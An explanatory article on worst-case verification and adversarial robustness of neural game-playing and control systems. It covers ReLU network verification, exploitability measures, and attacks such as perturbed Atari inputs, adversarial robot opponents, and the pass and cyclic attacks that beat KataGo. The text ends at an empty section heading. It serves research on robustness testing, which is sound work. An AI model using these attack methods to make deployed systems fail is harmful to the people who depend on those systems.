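# Worst-Case Verification and Adversarial Robustness of Learned Game-Playing and Control Systems

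## What is a worst-case guarantee for a learned component?

A worst-case guarantee is a statement that a system meets a given requirement in every case within a specified set, including cases nobody tried. Such guarantees are hard to get for neural networks because training, rather than a person, produces the rule a network follows. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or win games. The resulting network can perform very well on nearly all inputs and still fail badly on a few that look ordinary.

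Two systems recur throughout the subject. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go at superhuman strength but loses to opponents built to exploit it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45 small networks that are early prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft.

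### What a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers of units. A unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Katz and colleagues write a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i is the table of weights and B_i is the list of biases.

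A ReLU network with one input x and two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x. The hidden units have weights +1 and −1, and the output is the sum of their values. For x = 3 the hidden values are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3, so the output is 3 both times. The function is a straight line on either side of zero, with a kink at zero where one unit switches on and the other switches off. Larger ReLU networks have many more kinks, but they are still linear wherever the same units stay on. Each collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLU units and so up to 2^300 on-off patterns, roughly 10^90, which is far too many to survey by hand even though the weights specify the function completely.

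Hand-written rules come with information that matters for guarantees and that a trained network doesn't provide. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess program Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish's designers trusted that sum only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, and wrote a special search to resolve the others first. A programmer can therefore find the term that misjudged a position, and knows the conditions under which the rule was supposed to hold.

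Controllers show the same contrast. The turning rule in ACAS Xu began as a table of about 600 million scores, which engineers computed by dynamic programming, an optimisation method. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the storage. In simulation the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. But in the states where the table orders a turn, the network trained with the better of two objectives issued the same advisory 90 to 94% of the time. Anyone can look up an entry in the table, but there is no list of the states where the network departs from it.

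### How self-play and search make a player

A policy maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A value estimate predicts the outcome from the current state. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, gets both from one network. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for every legal move and a number v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). KataGo has the same design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's policy competes with top professionals even without looking ahead.

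Looking ahead is the job of the tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every branching taking the move c with the highest score

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value found so far beyond that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is how often the search has taken it, and N is the sum of these counts over all moves from that position. The formula and constant come from Wu's work on KataGo. At the end of the walk, the network evaluates one new position, and the search updates the averages along the path to it. After a set number of steps, the program plays a move that the search visited often. The number of positions it examines before each move is called its visits.

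The formula makes the search highly selective. Suppose the search has taken 600 steps and the policy gives an untried move a probability of 0.001. The second term for that move is then 1.1 × 0.001 × √600, or about 0.03, so the search will most likely not try it. This selectivity is a large part of the method's strength. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games. But selectivity also means that the search can repeat the network's misjudgements, which it was meant to correct.

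The training data come from self-play. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides of every game, using the search to choose moves. When a game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards actual results. The other term pulls the policy p towards π, the distribution over moves that the search arrived at. A better network makes for a better search, which gives the network better targets, and so on round. KataGo's main run took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games, with about 241 million training samples.

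A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are around 10^172 arrangements (many of them illegal). Almost all go unseen in training, which is not a defect in itself because networks are meant to generalise from samples. The more serious worry is that lines of play neither side would choose in self-play barely affect the value estimate, which approximates the expected result over self-play games. KataGo adds random noise to its policy during training so that the search will sometimes try unexpected moves. This widens the sample, but it still comes nowhere near covering the game.

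### Average case and worst case

A controller that picks the wrong action in one state out of a million scores 99.9999% on states drawn at random. Someone who tests 10,000 random states has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. If an opponent picks the state instead, the same controller fails every time.

Average-case performance is an expectation, E[L(x)], where L(x) is the loss on state x and x is drawn from some probability distribution. Worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over all x in some set. Unlike the expectation, the maximum does not depend on how common each state is, so more training can push the average loss towards zero without changing the maximum.

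A one-in-a-million failure rate can also mean frequent failures for a machine that acts continuously. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours, so if its states resembled random draws, it would fail nearly once a day on average, even with no opponent.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the gap on trained agents. One task was to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random initial pose. Random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while a search that had learned from the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent needed 33. The search controlled only the starting pose and did not need a hostile opponent.

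### The three parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has a specification (what counts as acceptable), a set of inputs or opponents it covers, and a model of the world it assumes. For a network alone, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) states the guarantee as the claim that, for every input x in a chosen region, the output N(x) satisfies a chosen property. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that a collision-avoidance network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here the specification is that the network outputs "clear of conflict", and the set is every combination of inputs with the distance above a threshold.

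That claim is a theorem about a function and includes hardly any model of the world, which limits what follows from it. Concluding that two aircraft will not collide also requires assumptions about how aircraft move, how promptly they follow an advisory and how wrong the sensors may be. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to any formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a research programme on the same division. It also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee where an outright proof is infeasible.

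The main obstacle to a worst-case guarantee depends on the system. In Go, the rules are an exact model of the world, and an opponent is anyone who makes legal moves. A specification might demand that the program never lose from a winning position, or might only cap its exploitability, which is roughly how much a perfectly prepared opponent could gain against it. The game is too large for either to be proved. For a car, even the environment model and the specification are hard to write. Seshia and colleagues point out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible to list all the variables the model should contain, and that a model loose enough to include everything will produce too many false alarms. There is also no mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it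 keeps a minimum distance from every object.

A true guarantee can be of little use. Katz and colleagues also proved that "clear of conflict" never appears when an intruder is close and on a collision course. A network that ignored its inputs and always ordered a strong left turn would also pass that check. Readers therefore have to examine all three parts of a certificate before relying on it, even when the proof is correct.

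### Refuting, proving, and what a verifier can promise

A guarantee is a claim about every member of a set, so a single counterexample refutes it. Passed tests prove it only if they cover the whole set, which is far from feasible for most sets of interest. The collision-avoidance networks, as *MUC-G4* (2025) describes them, are tiny by current standards, with five inputs each. Trying 1,000 values of each input gives 10^15 combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take over 30 years and still leave gaps between the grid points.

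Tests support a different, weaker claim. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a car drives a million miles without trouble, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. But they add that this inference no longer holds if, for example, human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. In an extreme case they cite, someone plants a hidden flaw in a network so that finding it without knowing the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher, and no realistic amount of testing would reveal it.

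A counterexample refutes a guarantee only if it shows a real failure. A lost game of Go always does, but a counterexample found in a model of traffic does so only if the model is accurate at that point, which someone has to check.

Proofs come from programs called verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always reaches a verdict if given enough time. In the toy network from earlier, the output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 when x ranges from −1 to 1. A verifier that bounds the two hidden units separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and concludes that the output is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a sound but incomplete verifier like this one may fail to prove a true property, but any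 proof it does find holds. A complete verifier could treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases, where the network is linear, and get the exact answer. However, the number of cases can double with every unit, so this can take a long time.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) also uses "sound" and "complete" for the mathematical description of the network that a verifier works on. A sound description misses none of the network's behaviours, and a complete one adds none. Missing behaviours can lead to a false certificate, while added ones can only stop the verifier from proving properties that are true. In the toy case, the added behaviour was both hidden units equalling 1 at once, which never happens.

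### What an attacker knows and can do

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, perhaps knowing the network's layout but not its weights. Attackers also differ in how many queries they can make, which *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on machine learning, grades from none, through one, to unlimited. NIST justifies studying white-box attacks as the way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. KataGo's attackers do have white-box access, because Wu put the code and the trained networks online.

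The worst case also includes an attacker who knows the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or retrains the attack against a defence already in place, so testing a defence only against older attacks does not show how it performs in the worst case.

What an attacker can do is separate from what it knows. Some attackers alter what the agent observes, for example by slightly disturbing a camera image. Others play as an opponent in the same game and control only their own moves. An attacker may also disturb the physics, with a gust of wind or a push. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that search a simulator for any disturbance of this kind that makes the system fail, or for the most likely one. Often the "attacker" involves no malice and simply represents the worst weather the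 system might face.

Only the attacker's powers matter for a proved guarantee, because they determine which inputs, moves or disturbances it has to cover. If the property holds for all of those, an attacker with full access to the weights has no advantage over one who is guessing. Without a proof, how soon an attacker finds a failure depends on what they know. Even with a proof, an attacker may still cause a failure by using powers the guarantee does not cover. For example, a certificate against small changes to a Go program's input does not protect it from an opponent who leaves the input alone and plays strange but legal moves.

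## How do attackers make a policy fail, and how is its worst case measured?

The earliest attacks on trained policies altered the policy's input. Later attacks used bystanders or an opponent's legal actions, or removed some of the policy's own options. A successful attack shows that a policy can fail, but a better attack might do more damage. Exploitability measures how much damage the best possible opponent could do, and it is much harder to determine.

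### Changing what the policy sees

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied an existing method for fooling image classifiers to networks that play games. The networks played four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders, from the screen image. The attacker could alter only the image the network received, not the game itself, and could change each pixel by at most ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

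The attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, adds to the image x the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

J measures how far the policy is from putting all its weight on the action it currently prefers, so increasing J pushes the policy away from that action. The attack assumes that this action is a good one. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases J, and the method moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the network were linear, no other change of that size would do more harm. Each change is tiny, but the input consisted of four images of 84 × 84 pixels, so the effects of 28,224 changes add up.

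With ε = 0.001, the attack often cut the score by half or more. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so rounding the altured image to 8 bits restores the original. The change is invisible to people, but an 8-bit camera would not transmit it, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the machine. Attacks that concentrated the same total change on a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, the best such change drew a fake ball below the real one.

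The attacker did not need the victim's weights. It could train its own network on the same game, compute the changes for that network and apply them to the victim. This was less effective than using the victim's weights, especially when the two networks were trained with different algorithms, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games.

### Playing against a fixed victim

Few attackers can directly change a policy's input. A pedestrian can step in front of a car's camera, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body in contests between two simulated robots. The contests were a penalty shootout, a race in which a runner has to get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling with either humanoid or four-legged robots. Each robot received its own joint positions and its opponent's.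 The victims were published policies trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

In Gleave and colleagues' attack, the adversary could play the victim any number of times but had no access to its weights. The victim did not learn during the attack, so it was effectively part of the adversary's environment. This reduced the two-player game to a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle. They rewarded the adversary for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing. They trained it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and the adversary's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

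In the race, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the adversary's pose was responsible, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by feeding it a constant, typical starting position for the opponent. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. Strange behavior alone does not explain the effect in this contest, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. In the penalty shootout, however, such opponents won as often as 30 to 50% of the time, so the victims in that game were also vulnerable to untrained opponents.

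The attack did not always work. In humanoid sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack also did poorly with the four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joint measurements to manipulate (15 instead of 24) is less able to confuse its victim. But they compared only two body types, and a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

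Retraining a victim against its adversary stopped that adversary, but running the attack again found a new one. A related attack later defeated KataGo.

### Third parties and missing actions

An adversary can attack a policy without taking part in the victim's contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral agents, which belong to no side, in StarCraft II battles and on simulated roads. The attacker controlled only these agents, and all other policies stayed fixed.

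In this setting, the victim's rewards are private, so the attacker cannot train its agents to minimise them directly. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded the agents for visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delay to its task. A neutral agent also sees only part of the scene, so a second network estimated the reward from the sequence of partial views. The attack reduced the victims' winning rate by 87 to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a highway and by 40% at an intersection. It requires an environment that outsiders can enter, such as a public road, so it does not apply to a two-player match.

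Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that can delete legal actions from the victim's list before a decision, as long as at least one remains. A broken motor or a withdrawn permission has the same effect. The victim does not know about the attacker and keeps learning while the deletions go on.

Most of the experiments used variants of Leduc poker, a miniature card game. In the largest, the victim could face 5,531 distinguishable situations. Its average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions available, −0.63 when actions were removed at random and −3.00 when a trained attacker chose which to remove, about 4.8 times as bad as random removal. Part of such a gap could arise because the two methods affect different numbers of situations. When Kujur made the numbers equal in the smallest Leduc game, the ratio was 2.2.

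The choice matters because forcing a move in situation h costs the victim roughly

ρ(h) × [Q(h, a\*) − Q(h, a_f)],

where ρ(h) is the probability of reaching h, and the Q terms are the expected results of the best action a\* and the forced action a_f. If a situation arises in a fifth of all hands and the forced action is worse by 2 units, the loss is 0.4 per hand. The damage is greatest in common situations where one action is much better than the others. In a small chase game on a grid, permanently removing the move "up" did no harm, since the victim went round another way. An attacker that chose a different move to remove in each position turned the victim's average reward from +0.70 to −0.58.

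This attacker has a degree of control that normally only a platform's operator has. The random figures are probably the better guide to typical damage from accidental faults, and the trained attacker's figures indicate how bad an unlucky combination of faults could be.

### Exploitability

The exact worst case against an opponent comes from the best response, the opposing policy that does at least as well as any other against one fixed player. Consider a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, σ) be the average payoff to a player with policy π against an opponent with policy σ, and let v\* be the payoff to that player when both sides play perfectly. Then

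exploitability(π) = v\* − min_σ v(π, σ).

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and averages the result over the two seats, since the first and second player may face different situations. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v\* is 0, because choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against anyone. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Always choosing rock gains 0 on average, and always choosing scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game.

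A perfect opponent, who mixes the three options evenly, would gain no advantage over this player. A player can therefore draw a match against perfect play and still have a weakness that a specialist would exploit in every game.

Exploitability is a cruder measure in chess and Go, which have no luck or hidden information. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, an attacker who finds one winning line can repeat it every game. Timbers and colleagues note that a program beaten this way is as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

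### Exact values and lower bounds

Computing a best response means fixing the player's policy and working backwards from the ends of the game, keeping the action with the best average result for the opponent at each of the opponent's decisions. In poker, this average has to cover the cards the player might hold, since the opponent cannot see them. The conventional method visits the entire game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presents a technique for games as large as poker that can often avoid this and divides well among many processors.

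Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has about 10^14 decision points, and Timbers and colleagues describe calculating a policy's exact worst case in it as barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10^160 decision points and Go about 10^170. A machine that processed a billion decision points a second would take about 28 hours for limit hold'em but 10^161 seconds for Go, so no conceivable hardware could complete the exact calculation for Go.

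The remaining option is to build the strongest opponent possible and measure its winnings. The formula takes the minimum over all opponents, so any particular opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which may be far below the true value. For example, someone who tested the rock-paper-scissors player only against rock and scissors would conclude that it could not be exploited.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent for poker, called the local best response. It infers from the bets which hands the program may hold, looks a short way ahead, and uses a simple rule of thumb for the rest of the hand. They found that leading programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in a 2016 computer poker competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Always folding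 loses 0.75 big blinds a hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Programs that saved memory by treating similar hands alike lost more than 3 big blinds a hand. A lower bound is enough to support this finding, because a better attacker could only increase the measured losses.

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule of thumb with a network trained against the fixed player and guided by a tree search, much as in AlphaZero. They tested it on simple poker players whose exact exploitability is known. The figures below are in big blinds, summed over both seats.

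| Player under attack | Exact value | Trained best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The local method does well against the player who always calls, because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. Against random play, it misses about a third of the exploitability. So a bound can be tighter for one victim than for another, and in a large game there is no exact value to compare it with.

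Timbers and colleagues also attacked versions of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. In Go, the attacker learned a highly effective exploit at every search budget they gave the victim, although more search made the exploit take significantly longer to find. The exploit relied on a difference in scoring. Human players remove stones that cannot escape capture before they count, and by their count AlphaZero would have won, but most computer Go environments leave those stones on the board. AlphaZero's policy gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly explored it until the board was nearly full. The value estimate then rated the pass as a certain win, so AlphaZero passed and lost. This is a real failure under the rules used, but it gives little evidence of how well the program fights for territory.

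In chess, the attacker beat a version of the agent saved early in training, after 50,000 steps, but failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the later versions were robust, especially since the finished agent could not beat Stockfish above level 5.

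### Equal in a match, unequal under attack

Two players can be about equally strong in a match and still differ widely in exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) gives an example from the card game Legends of Code and Magic. ByteRL, the leading program, plays without search. Rubin built an agent that samples the cards its opponent might hold and searches for a good turn against those samples. With one set of assumptions about the opponent's deck, this agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

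Rubin then trained an attacker against each of them, following an earlier published attack on ByteRL. The attacker's win rate settled at 90.1% against ByteRL and at 61.9% against the search agent. Against a second version of the search agent, which sampled more possible hands, the attacker's win rate was 69.3%.

The players under attack were probably not equally matched. The search agent knew its opponent's deck list during the attacks but not in the even match, and knowing the list makes it stronger. It also searched fewer samples during the attacks. Rubin ran only one attack per defender, too few to explain why the version with more samples did worse. Still, the gap was more than 20 points in both cases, so search probably helped against this type of attacker. A stronger attacker might narrow the gap, since these win rates too are only lower bounds on the worst case.

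### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

All these measurements rely on whole games, and a lost game does not show which decision was wrong. No person can reliably score positions to check a superhuman chess program. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead compare the program's scores with each other. If the true scores of related positions must satisfy a known relation, the program's scores should satisfy it too. If they do not, at least one is wrong, though the check does not show which.

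They applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, with the same scores from −1 to +1:

- Playing the only legal move should leave the expected outcome unchanged.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference when there are no pawns and castling is impossible.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should make no difference once the players' roles are swapped as well.
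- Playing the program's own recommended move should barely change the expected outcome.

Leela usually gave equivalent boards similar scores. Among 200,000 pawnless positions, the scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

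Raising the number of search visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies, they found up to nine times as many severe failures. Stockfish also failed every type of check, although most of its scores agreed closely.

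Later work suggests that shallow search causes part of the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found inconsistencies for every relation they tested. Martin and colleagues reproduced these inconsistencies at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but found the engine much more consistent in deeper searches, on positions from real games and in other versions of Stockfish. They report that the differences disappeared for each position beyond a certain depth.

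Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the models' evaluations of 500 pawnless positions with their evaluations of the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even for the most consistent model, the two evaluations were within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of cases. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal, so much of the inconsistency may come from reading the board rather than judging it.

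Passing these checks proves little, because an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four, and an engine can also make the same mistake on every equivalent board. Another approach compares a policy with other policies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search through situations in simulated football that keeps those where a reference policy does better than the policy under test. The reference policy need not be stronger overall. If it gets a better result from the same starting position, the tested policy could have done better there, even if nobody knows what perfect play would be.

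## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues adapted the attack on simulated robots to KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the two adversaries they trained. One won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The other captured a large ring of KataGo's stones, and it won most of its games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move. Human players have since learned to capture such rings themselves.

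### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), a study of the tension between groups, therefore uses liberties to measure how vulnerable a group is.

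An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. An opponent can fill a group's only eye as the last move of a capture. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent would have to fill both at once, so the group is alive, meaning nobody can capture it. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computers need a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, usually Tromp-Taylor scoring. It gives players a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that borders only their colour. Empty regions that touch both colours score for neither player. A few stray black stones can therefore stop White from scoring a whole region that human players would award to White. KataGo's version of the rule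 first removes stray stones from areas that are provably secure, but it leaves stones that only look dead.

### How the adversary learns

As in the robot contests, the adversary plays game after game against a frozen victim, KataGo. It trains only on positions where it was its turn to move, so that it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues let it query KataGo's network on any position but not read the weights, so the method also applies to programs that an attacker can run but not inspect.

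The main change is to the tree search. In self-play, one network can predict the moves of both sides because both are the same player. An adversary that searched this way would plan against an opponent like itself. So when the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it samples a move from KataGo's policy. On its own turns, it uses the usual search formula.

The simpler variant of the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. A more exact variant runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take up to about 2.5 million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues mostly used the simpler variant.

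The adversary's network starts from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the access restriction, and a random start also makes training more likely to find a weakness than to produce a slightly stronger ordinary player. But a random player loses every game to KataGo, so it can't learn from the results alone. With KataGo's training method, the network also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which it can do even from games it loses.

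The adversary also trains against easier opponents first, starting with an early KataGo network and moving on to a later one once it wins more than half its games. In the longer of the two training runs, Wang and colleagues then raised the final network's visits in steps up to 131,072, waiting at each step until the adversary won 75% of its games. That final network, which they call Latest, was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. The adversary's network is much smaller and needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position.

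### The pass attack

One adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's Latest network playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train Latest. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaves some stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo could capture those stones but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The corner counts for the adversary, but most of KataGo's area counts for neither player because it borders stones of both colours.

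In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost exactly, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo evaluated them wrongly because they differ too much from positions in its self-play games.

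KataGo would have won these games by human rules, but passing was a real error under the rules it had trained on. The network receives the scoring rule as part of its input, and the rule used in these games was the most common one in its training. Wang and colleagues had also switched off its options for human-style play. Both facts count against the suggestion, made by some people, that KataGo passed because it had learned, or been configured, to play as humans do. The error would hardly matter in a game against a person.

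The pass attack also depends on KataGo searching very little. Against Latest with 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games. With the more exact model of the victim, it won 88%, but this fell to 8% at 16 visits, and at 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. Even a crude script that placed stones at random along the outermost free edge won 45% of games against Latest when Latest played Black without search.

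Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the pass adversary. The rule had little effect on normal strength. When both sides used 2,048 visits, Latest with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against Latest without it.

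But the rule created a new weakness. Two opposing groups sometimes share their last two liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the rule forces KataGo to play. Another adversary learned to set up this standoff. It consistently beat the version with the rule but lost to the version without it.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule. The training took 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of the computation used to train Latest. It used less than 2% as many games as Latest's training, but the later games took a lot of computation because the victim was searching heavily.

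The adversary's strategy changed during training. After about 220 million training steps, it surrounded KataGo's large groups with many stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo did not respond to the large group itself running out of liberties. This worked against Latest without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked groups that form a closed ring, and towards 500 million its traps became deep enough to work against search too.

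Wang and colleagues describe a typical game against KataGo's Latest network with the passing rule and 1,600 visits. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. KataGo's stones gradually enclosed this group until they joined up in a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring, so that there were enemy stones both inside and outside it.

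Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and from then on it could not avoid losing the ring. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

The results below are all against the Latest network, with the adversary using 600 visits.

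| Passing rule | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| No | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Yes | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| No | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| No | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| No | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did as well without the passing rule as with it, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the rule. Its games tend to end with a large margin for one side, because it gives away most of the board and loses heavily if it fails to capture the ring. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won seven by more than 100 points and one by 47.5, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

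### Why more search did not solve the problem

A 72% win rate over only 50 games is compatible with a true rate between about 57 and 84%, so the drop from 82% could be chance. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the ten-million-visit games in reasonable time, which makes a search somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, far longer than most users could wait.

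More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary trained against heavier search sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the losing mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier version, which faced a KataGo that searched much less. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

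An unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but a limited one can repeat the network's misjudgements. If the network rates the ring as safe, a move that defends it seems to waste a turn. The search then has to reach the capture before it finds anything that contradicts that rating.

The adversary's own search has weaknesses. In each of ten games that it lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, it had built a ring or a near-ring. In four of them, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it. In some of these cases, this happened because its search modelled a KataGo that does not look ahead, so it did not expect KataGo to defend in time.

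### Other programs and human players

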